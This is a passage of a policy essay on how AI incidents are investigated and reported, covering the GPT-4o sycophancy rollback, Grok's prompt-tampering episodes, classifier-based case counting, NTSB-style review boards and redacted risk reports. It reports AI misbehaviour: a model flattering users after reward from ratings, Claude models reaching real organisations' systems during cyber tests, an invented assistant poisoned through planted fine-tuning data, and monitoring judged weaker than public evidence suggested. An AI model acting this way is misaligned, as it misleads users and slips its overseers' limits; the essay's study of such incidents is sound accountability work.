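OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) describes the company's own inquiry into the GPT-4o update. OpenAI began releasing the update on Thursday 24 April 2025 and finished the next day. By Sunday it was clear that the model was flattering users, validating their doubts and encouraging impulsive actions. OpenAI changed the system prompt late that night, and on Monday it began restoring the previous version of the model, which took about 24 hours.

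*Sycophancy in GPT-4o* (2025) quotes OpenAI's first explanation, given on 29 April, that it had focused too much on short-term feedback. Three days later, OpenAI gave a more complicated explanation, saying that the update had combined several changes that looked beneficial separately, including new ways of using feedback, memory and more recent data.

One change had added a reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. During this kind of training, the model writes answers, reward signals score them, and the developer adjusts the model to make high-scoring answers more likely. OpenAI believed that the changes together had weakened its main reward signal, which had been limiting flattery. Users sometimes prefer agreeable answers, so their ratings had probably increased the flattery. OpenAI had also seen cases in which memory added to it, but had no evidence that this happened broadly.

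OpenAI called this an early assessment and wrote that each change "may have played a part". Ezell and colleagues reasonably conclude that the cause was not obvious even to OpenAI. A firmer answer would require retraining the model with different combinations of the changes. If each change can be included or left out, three changes give eight combinations and ten give 1,024. OpenAI's account describes no such experiment, so its explanation is a plausible hypothesis from people who knew the system well.

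The company had tested the new version against the old one before release but missed the problem. Scores on its standard tests generally looked good, and the small group of users who tried the update seemed to like it. Some expert testers felt the model's behaviour was slightly off, but none of the tests that could have delayed the release measured flattery. User approval was a particularly poor way to detect it, because people may well give better ratings to a model that flatters them.

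The repair could also mislead an investigator about the cause. According to OpenAI, the new system prompt removed much of the harm before the company restored the old model. But an instruction can suppress a fault that came from training, so this does not show that the system prompt had caused the flattery. Nor should a company's quick fix count as an admission about where the fault was.

### The Grok prompt changes

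For several hours on 14 May 2025, Grok brought up "white genocide" in South Africa in reply to unrelated posts on X, including a baseball podcast's question about a player's statistics. xAI said that someone had made an unauthorised change to Grok's prompt at about 3:15 a.m. that day, directing it to give a specific response on a political topic, according to a statement reproduced in 404 Media's *Why Did Grok Start Talking About ‘White Genocide’?* (2025). The company reversed the change. It said that whoever made it had bypassed the normal review of prompt changes, according to Bloomberg Law's *Musk’s xAI Blames Rogue Tampering for ‘White Genocide’ Glitches* (2025).

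Few causes are easier to find than this one, because the time and wording of the change were known and it was obviously connected to the subject of the replies. An investigator with the change log could check whether the replies began after the edit and stopped after its reversal, then run the same posts through the system with and without the added line. Even here, matching the change to other records takes some care. xAI gave the time in Pacific Standard Time although California was on daylight time, so the stated time could be off by an hour.

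Outsiders had to rely on xAI for most of this. The company later published Grok's system prompts on GitHub, so anyone can look for a suspicious instruction, provided the published text is what the product uses. The Decoder's *xAI reverses Grok's prompt changes after racist responses* (2025) notes that xAI had blamed an unauthorised change for a similar episode in February. The log also doesn't show why one person could change the prompt of a public chatbot without approval twice in three months. To find out, an investigator would need access records and interviews.

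Another Grok failure that July shows how to proceed when investigators can find a change in the log but can't tell which part of it caused the harm. Grok had begun calling itself "MechaHitler", as NPR's *Elon Musk's AI chatbot, Grok, started calling itself 'MechaHitler'* (2025) reported. According to the xAI statement in Engadget's *Grok team apologizes for the chatbot's 'horrific behavior'*, a software update at about 11 p.m. on 7 July brought old instructions back into use for 16 hours.

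xAI then removed instructions and ran experiments to find the ones responsible. Willison (2025) reproduces the three it named. One told Grok that it was "not afraid to offend people who are politically correct". Another told it to reflect the tone and context of the post it was answering, and the third to reply like a human and keep the exchange engaging. The last two look harmless, and an investigator who merely read the list might have passed over them. An instruction to match the tone of a post can become dangerous when the post is hateful.

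| | Grok, May 2025 | Grok, July 2025 | GPT-4o, April 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| What had changed | One addition to the prompt | A software update that restored old instructions | Several parts of the training |
| How the company looked for the cause | Traced an edit to the prompt | Removed instructions and tested again | Reviewed the changes and formed a hypothesis |
| What a direct test requires | The prompt and the model | The prompts and the model | New training runs |
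| How precise the finding was | One edit, with a time | Three lines | Several changes that "may have" combined |

Causes in training are sometimes easier to find. From GPT-5.1 onwards, OpenAI's models increasingly mentioned goblins and gremlins in their metaphors. OpenAI's *Where the goblins came from* (2026) explains that the habit grew over several versions, and no test score had moved sharply enough to point to a particular change. The clue was that ChatGPT's "Nerdy" personality, an optional writing style, produced only 2.5% of responses but 66.7% of the mentions, according to The Decoder's *ChatGPT's goblin obsession may be hilarious*.

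Those figures mean that, on average, a Nerdy response mentioned goblins about 78 times as often as other responses did. OpenAI traced the mentions to a reward signal for that personality that had accidentally favoured such metaphors, and further training had spread the habit to other styles. Investigators can use the same approach for a harmful behaviour. Before testing hundreds of training changes, they should compare how often the behaviour occurs across languages, products, personality settings and account types, and look first at what is unique to the group with the highest rate.

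### Finding the other people affected

Once a company has found a cause, or even just a distinctive kind of harmful reply, it can search its logs for other cases. It usually needs a classifier, a program that flags conversations likely to contain the behaviour. Every classifier flags some conversations wrongly, which lowers its precision, the share of flagged conversations that are real cases. It also misses some real cases, which lowers its recall, the share of real cases that it flags.

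Suppose a classifier flags 1,000 conversations with a precision of 60% and a recall of 50%. About 600 of the flags are correct, and they make up half of all real cases, so the true total is about 1,200. A company that announced 1,000 cases would undercount them, and one that read every flag and announced 600 would report only half the total. A precision of 60% is realistic, and close to what Moore and colleagues found for their automatic labels of violent thoughts.

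Investigators can measure a classifier's precision, the share of its flags that are correct, by reading a random sample of them. Recall, the share of all real cases that it flags, is much harder to measure because it depends on cases nobody has found. If a classifier correctly flags 600 cases but misses another 600 scattered among ten million unflagged conversations, a random sample of 1,000 of those conversations would probably contain none of the missed cases. Investigators can instead collect cases that came to light in other ways, such as through complaints or lawsuits, and see how many the classifier catches. If it catches 20 of 40 such cases, the true recall could be anywhere from about 35% to 65%, and the total number of cases from roughly 920 to 1,700. Cases that led to complaints are probably more blatant than the rest and easier to catch, which would make these estimates of the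 total too low.

Finding a very rare behaviour requires searching every record. After the Hugging Face breach, Anthropic reviewed 141,006 of its own cybersecurity test runs and found three incidents in which Claude models had reached the real systems of three organisations, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI says it has overtaken Anthropic*. At that rate of one in 47,000, a random sample of 1,000 runs would have had only about a 2% chance of including any of the incidents.

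Investigators who ask a model to list the kinds of harm in a set of complaints should settle the categories before counting anything, because the model may choose different categories each time. Bagal, Ganta and Chellingi (2026), in *Same Feedback, Different Answer*, repeatedly gave Claude Opus 4.8 the same 1,000 customer comments and asked for the main themes. On average, less than a quarter of the themes in one run matched those in another. When the system used a fixed list of categories, with each comment already sorted, about 90% matched, and the counts for matching themes were identical. The researchers also point out that consistent answers can still be wrong.

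To estimate how many cases a release caused, investigators can compare rates before and after it. They need rates because the number of cases will rise as usage grows, even if the system stays the same. Suppose a harmful reply occurred in 40 of every million conversations before a release and in 90 of every million afterwards. If people had 20 million conversations after the release, there were about 1,800 cases. At the old rate, 800 would have been expected, so 1,000 were extra. Investigators cannot tell from these figures which of the 1,800 cases were the extra ones.

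Something else may have changed in the same week, such as a news story that led more people to write about suicide. A gradual release helps to rule this out, because users who have not yet received the update see the same news. If the rate rises only among those who have it, the update is the likely reason. The GPT-4o update reached everyone within about two days, leaving little time for this comparison, though OpenAI also had the small group that had tried it earlier. Investigators should also measure the classifier's errors separately for each version. A new model may phrase the same harmful advice differently, so a classifier built on the old wording can miss it and wrongly show an improvement.

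The number of flagged conversations doesn't show how many people were harmed, because one person in a crisis may account for fifty of them, while hundreds of others may have read a flattering reply and ignored it. The company can group conversations by account, then look first for accounts with many flags, signs of a crisis or a sudden end to use. But some people use several accounts or share one, and a person who stopped writing may have lost interest. OpenAI's description of the GPT-4o update gives no estimate of how many people the update affected. Estimating that would require contacting a sample of users who received the update and a sample who did not, and asking both groups the same questions about their health.

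## Who should investigate, and how findings should be reported

Rerunning a conversation thousands of times, or searching millions of logs for similar cases, takes money, skill and access to the company's systems. The findings therefore depend heavily on who investigates.

| Investigator | Independence | Technical skill | Power to demand evidence | Duty to publish |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The developer itself | None | Usually the best | Full, over its own records | Little beyond what reporting laws require |
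| Regulator | Good, though its own rules may be part of the problem | Often short of AI specialists | Strong, within its field | Varies; it may never release the evidence |
| Court | Good | Depends on the experts each side hires | Strong, once someone sues | Judgments are public; settlements often are not |
| Safety board | Good, and separate from the regulator | Strong in transport; untested on chatbots | Strong, for events the law assigns to it | Publishes its reports |
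| Insurer | Has money at stake | Can hire specialists | Can refuse to pay a claim | None |
| Outside evaluators | Depends on their terms and ties | Often high | None | Depends on their terms |

Anthropic's search for break-ins by its own models illustrates what a developer can and can't do alone. Its first search found three incidents. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) explains that this search missed a set of transcripts containing a fourth incident, from January. Staff noticed the omission in August while collecting records for METR. Anthropic then widened the search to about 481 million transcripts. A first scan flagged 9.2 million of them, and Claude reviewed those without finding another case of similar severity. Few outsiders would have the resources for a search that large. But Anthropic noticed the gap only while preparing to show its records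 to someone else. It also used Claude to judge the conduct of Claude models, and an outsider might want to check those judgments with a different model.

Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, proposed in September 2026 that every leading developer give evaluators such as METR ongoing access similar to an employee's, partly so that they can report incidents. Anthropic immediately committed to this. Amodei compared the arrangement to the way regulators sometimes place supervisors inside banks. Gyges (2026) responds in *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?* that METR has too few staff, is too close to Anthropic, and has no authority that Anthropic can't revoke. METR discloses that some of its staff have strong social ties to employees of AI companies. Gyges is right about authority because, unlike Anthropic, a bank can't dismiss its supervisors. Evaluators are therefore a poor substitute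 for a regulator, but they can still be useful, as the fourth incident suggests.

Insurers have a different kind of leverage, because a company that wants its claim paid has a strong reason to cooperate. *Underwriting the Agent Economy* (Trout, Koyejo and colleagues, 2026) recommends that insurers encourage or require a structured forensic report before they settle a major claim, and that they keep lists of approved AI specialists who can respond to an incident. However, an insurer's investigators may stop once they know whether the policy covers the loss. Most of the risk from AI agents also falls under older kinds of policy that don't mention AI, and these are unlikely to call for such a report.

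### How the National Transportation Safety Board works

The NTSB began in 1967 as an independent agency inside the US Department of Transportation. Congress made it fully independent of the department in 1974 because the department regulates transport, and an accident may reveal faults in the department's work. The president nominates the five board members and the Senate confirms them for five-year terms. These fixed terms offer some protection from political pressure, though the White House removed the board's vice chairman in 2025.

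An investigator separate from the regulator can report the regulator's failures more easily than the regulator could itself. In January 2024, a panel covering an unused exit blew off an Alaska Airlines Boeing 737 as it climbed away from Portland, Oregon. Four bolts that should have secured the panel had been missing since before Boeing delivered the aircraft. The NTSB named Boeing's failure to train, guide and oversee its factory staff as the probable cause, and listed ineffective oversight by the regulator, the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), as a contributing factor.

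Boeing took part in that investigation. The NTSB invites companies, unions and regulators to become "parties" if it needs their technical knowledge. Their engineers help collect and check the facts, but the NTSB writes the analysis and decides the cause. Parties can't send lawyers or insurers' representatives, and they can't release information from the investigation without permission. In June 2024, after Boeing had discussed the case with reporters, the NTSB cut off its access to investigative material. The NTSB could risk losing Boeing's cooperation because it can subpoena a company's records.

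The NTSB publishes its reports and addresses its recommendations to named organisations, which don't have to follow them. Recipients have carried out 82% of the more than 13,000 recommendations that the NTSB has closed. In 2025 it also counted 356 safety improvements that its investigations had prompted without a formal recommendation. The 82% leaves out recommendations that are still open, and the NTSB itself decides when a response is good enough, but the figure is still high for an agency that can't force anyone to act. One likely reason is that the FAA can turn a recommendation to airlines into a binding rule. No US regulator has comparable authority over the design of chatbots, so an AI board's recommendations might have less effect.

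A full investigation often takes more than a year, but the NTSB can recommend changes before it finishes. On 29 January 2025 an army helicopter and an airliner collided near Washington, killing all 67 people on board. The NTSB issued urgent recommendations on helicopter routes 37 days later, and determined the probable cause early the next year. An AI board would need to be able to do the same, because the model involved in an incident may be off the market before a full report is ready.

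### Proposals for an AI equivalent

A framework written in 2026 for Utah's Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy copies the NTSB's approach most directly. The office runs a regulatory sandbox, which exempts companies from certain rules so they can test products under supervision. Michelle Sipics, a fellow at the Aspen Policy Academy, a nonpartisan training programme, proposes that when such a product causes harm, officials, developers and industry experts should look for the root cause together, to prevent harm rather than to enforce rules. StateScoop's *Should states treat AI incidents like aviation accidents, and investigate?* reports that companies in the sandbox would also sign a pledge to publish the findings.

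This is a sensible place to start, since Utah can require the pledge from companies that want an exemption. But the pledge would not cover developers that never join the sandbox, probably including the makers of most chatbots used in Utah. The office that granted an exemption would also help investigate any harm that followed, so the arrangement lacks the separation that Congress wanted for the NTSB.

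*Message Incoming* (Croxton, Robusto and colleagues, 2024), published by the Federation of American Scientists, proposes a voluntary reporting hub, probably at the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), at a cost of $10 million to $25 million a year. The hub is modeled on the system through which pilots and others confidentially report safety problems to NASA, although some people describe it as an NTSB for AI. NASA shares what it learns with the FAA but withholds the reporters' names. NIST, like NASA, doesn't punish the companies it would hear from.

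The hub would accept reports of both incidents and hazards, ask for as much detail as possible but require very little, and protect employees who report their employer. Companies that let others see a redacted version of their reports would get fuller access to everyone else's. Staff could follow up credible threats, but the proposal doesn't give them power to compel evidence, so the hub would be good at noticing that several companies have had the same problem but much less able to establish why a particular person died.

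DiMolfetta (2026), in *Bipartisan bill would create cyber and AI review board*, reported in November that a bipartisan bill in Congress would create such a board, following a series of technology outages. The same week, 26 House members formed a caucus on AI safety that plans legislation on responding to AI security incidents (Smalley, 2026, *Lawmakers launch new AI safety caucus amid rising security concerns*). Seven of them are Republicans, which matters because the White House opposes regulating AI. The review board bill, like the FRONTIER Act, will lapse in early January 2027 unless Congress passes it first.

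The Cyber Safety Review Board, set up in 2022 inside the Department of Homeland Security, had members from government and technology companies but no subpoena power. It still wrote a blunt report on how hackers had got into Microsoft's email service. In January 2025, the department dismissed all the board's members while they were investigating another large breach. A bill to create a new board would need to give it its own legal footing, subpoena power and members whom the department under review can't dismiss.

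### Objections

An AI board could easily receive more small cases than it could investigate. If one in a million of ChatGPT's 800 million weekly users had a serious incident each week, that product alone would account for more than 41,000 incidents a year. The NTSB completed 1,436 reports in 2025, of which its board members adopted only 18 and left the rest to staff. An AI board could divide its work in the same way, keeping full investigations for deaths, new kinds of failure and faults that may affect many people. It could also investigate similar cases together, as the NTSB is doing with Waymo's school bus incidents. The board would still need to hear about small cases to decide which ones to investigate, so a reporting hub and a board would work better together than separately.

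Finding experts is a harder problem, because most people who can examine large models work for the companies that build them or for a few small evaluation groups. The NTSB fills gaps in expertise by borrowing engineers from the organizations involved in an accident. After an air crash, the airline, the aircraft maker, the engine maker and the pilots' union often want different findings, so each has a reason to catch the others' mistakes. After a death linked to a chatbot, one company may employ everyone who understands the model. A board could invite engineers from rival developers under strict confidentiality rules, but a developer would probably object to letting competitors see its model.

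Companies and users also have information that should stay private. US law bars the NTSB from releasing cockpit voice recordings, which can contain a pilot's last words, but the agency publishes a transcript of the parts that bear on the accident. A board could likewise withhold the full record of a dead user's conversations and publish only the relevant parts. The board would have no stake in which parts it picks, unlike a company that quotes from a log in its own defence.

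A further objection is that nobody agrees on what a safe model is or how to measure it. Cotra (2026), in *Evidence about risk should be transparent*, argues that people talk of "verifying" and "auditing" AI companies before the science supports it, and that safety standards can't develop if readers have to rely on opaque judgement. Sidhu and colleagues find similar disagreement about what an incident report is for: some frameworks require enough detail to explain the cause, while others are only meant to identify events that deserve an investigation. This disagreement is a good reason for a board not to certify models as safe, but a weaker reason not to investigate, because investigators can establish that a chatbot gave someone information about suicide methods, and which instruction made that more likely, before anyone agrees on an acceptable rate of such responses. Publishing the reports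 would also let people criticise the methods, which is one way standards develop.

### Blame-free inquiry and lawsuits

People are more likely to admit a mistake to someone who can't punish them for it, which is the argument for blame-free inquiries. US aviation has both blame-free inquiries and lawsuits, although the two seem to conflict because families who sue need to prove fault. Those families can't use the NTSB's conclusions, but they can use much of the factual material it publishes. The FAA generally doesn't penalise pilots for unintentional violations they report promptly to NASA, but that protection doesn't cover accidents or crimes.

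These protections were meant mainly for individuals. If the remote worker who gave Waymo's car the wrong answer in Austin was handling several requests at once, investigators need to know, and the worker should be able to tell them without losing their job. But if the protections also shielded a company from the courts over its decision to release a model without testing it for flattery, they would remove one of the main reasons to test.

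A company might also use a blame-free inquiry to hide evidence, by giving its records to the board and then claiming they are confidential. A law can prevent this by protecting what people tell the board and what the board concludes, but not the company's own logs, which a court could still order the company to produce. Companies may well cooperate less under such a rule. With 33 coordinated cases pending, OpenAI's lawyers would probably advise it to share very little with anyone, so an inquiry into a death can't depend on voluntary cooperation.

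Lawsuits can also produce safety lessons. In the Closed Claims Project, American anaesthetists pooled the files of malpractice claims to find out what had gone wrong. Trout and colleagues credit the resulting best practices with helping to sharply reduce deaths. Because the claims had closed, the researchers' conclusions couldn't affect anybody's case. Waiting for claims to close is a drawback for AI, because the developer may have replaced the model several times by then.

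### When the public version leaves something out

A public report can mislead even if every sentence in it is true. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026), published in August with redactions, covers the risk that its models might cause a catastrophe by acting against their developers' intentions. Anthropic judged that risk low as of July. In METR's October review, Jurkovic and colleagues, who had seen the internal version, said their best guess was that Anthropic was right. But they based this mainly on the models' limited capabilities, not on Anthropic's safeguards or training, and called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment". Examples missing from the public version also led them to think Anthropic's monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested.

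Someone with only the public version could reasonably have trusted the monitoring and expected the risk to stay low as the models improved. That expectation is wrong if the risk is low because the models have limited capabilities, since a more capable model would not have the same limits. Both readers would describe the risk in July as low, but they would disagree about what Anthropic should do before its next release. The same can happen after an accident if a company removes the log entries that show how close its safeguards came to failing.

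METR has developed a partial remedy. For METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), Anthropic could redact anything non-public, but METR had the right to disclose whether Anthropic had done so and whether any finding depended significantly on the missing material. METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026), which covers Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI, includes a one-sentence statement near the top that, except where noted, the companies redacted nothing important to the conclusions. In a review of an earlier Anthropic report on sabotage risk, METR (2026) listed public and non-public evidence separately. Readers still have to trust METR's account of the non-public evidence, but they know which conclusions depend on it.

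### What a final report should contain

| Part | What belongs in it | A mistake to avoid |
|---|---|---|
| Terms | Who asked for the investigation and paid for it, what the company could veto or redact, and any ties between them | Mentioning the company's veto only in an appendix |
| Established facts | Events that the records support, with the source of each, and times marked as known or estimated | Listing an inference as a fact |
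| Inferred causes | Each suspected cause, how confident the investigator is, and the access behind that judgement | Giving one level of confidence for the whole report |
| Requests and refusals | Each record requested, the date, the reply, and which findings the gap affects | Writing "no evidence of a fault" when nobody supplied the evidence |
| Alternatives | Each other explanation, how the investigator tested it, and the result | Ruling something out after a handful of runs |
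| Recommendations | A named recipient, a specific action, a date, and a way to check that it happened | "Improve safeguards" |

The list of requests protects the reader and sometimes the investigator. In the Benavides case, a useful entry would have recorded Tesla's answer that it had no snapshot and the two identifiers Tesla had searched for. Anyone who later found the file would have known which answer was wrong. Dehghantanha and Homayoun recommend documenting such gaps in the report whenever the company won't disclose what the investigator needs.

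They also grade each finding by the access behind it. In their invented case of the financial assistant, the graded findings might read:

- **High confidence:** Planted examples in the fine-tuning data led the assistant to favour the fraudulent product. The provider traced the behaviour to them using the model's internals and training records.
- **Medium confidence:** The suspect document did not cause the behaviour by itself, and the transaction checks ran as configured. The firm established this from its own logs and tests, without access to the model.
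- **Low confidence:** The assistant promoted the product systematically. The regulator tested a stand-in model, and the provider has since changed the original.

Access is a useful starting point for these grades, but investigators shouldn't grade on access alone. Someone with only a complete, undisputed transcript can be almost certain of what a chatbot wrote, while OpenAI had every record of the flattering GPT-4o update and could still offer only a hypothesis about the cause. More access mostly raises the confidence an investigator could reach about a cause, but how much confidence they can justify depends on the tests. It therefore helps to state with each grade what would change it, such as "a replay on the original model would raise this to medium". Dehghantanha and Homayoun acknowledge that the field has no agreed vocabulary for uncertainty, so a report should define "high", "medium"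 and "low".

A report can recommend a precaution that causes little disruption and is reversible even if investigators have only medium or even low confidence in the cause, provided it explains that it is doing so. An example is the pause at school times that the Austin school district wanted from Waymo.

### What incident databases can learn

Croxton and colleagues think that the news stories behind public databases such as the AI Incident Database cover only a small fraction of incidents, and that the databases are better suited to holding developers publicly accountable than to guiding government policy. Good investigation reports would greatly improve the entries. If each entry listed the model version, contributing factors and recommendations in standard fields, a researcher could find every case in which a memory feature played a part, or check whether a developer had already received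 a warning about the same fault.

The databases could also record how firmly investigators had established a cause. Sidhu and colleagues describe one classification scheme that already marks each label as "known" or "potential". Under that scheme, the remote worker's error in Austin should be a "potential" cause until the NTSB decides, and editors would have to update the entry when the final report appeared. Editors would also need to check how each investigator defined its confidence grades before comparing them, because one company's "high confidence" may be another's "medium".

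Even with excellent reports, researchers could not use a database to measure how common a harm is, because investigators choose the worst and strangest cases, and their reports rarely include the number of conversations or miles in which nothing went wrong. The database would also lack any details a company redacted and any confidential report that a government hub never releases. If two developers each settle a similar case privately, the database may contain no sign that the fault has occurred twice.
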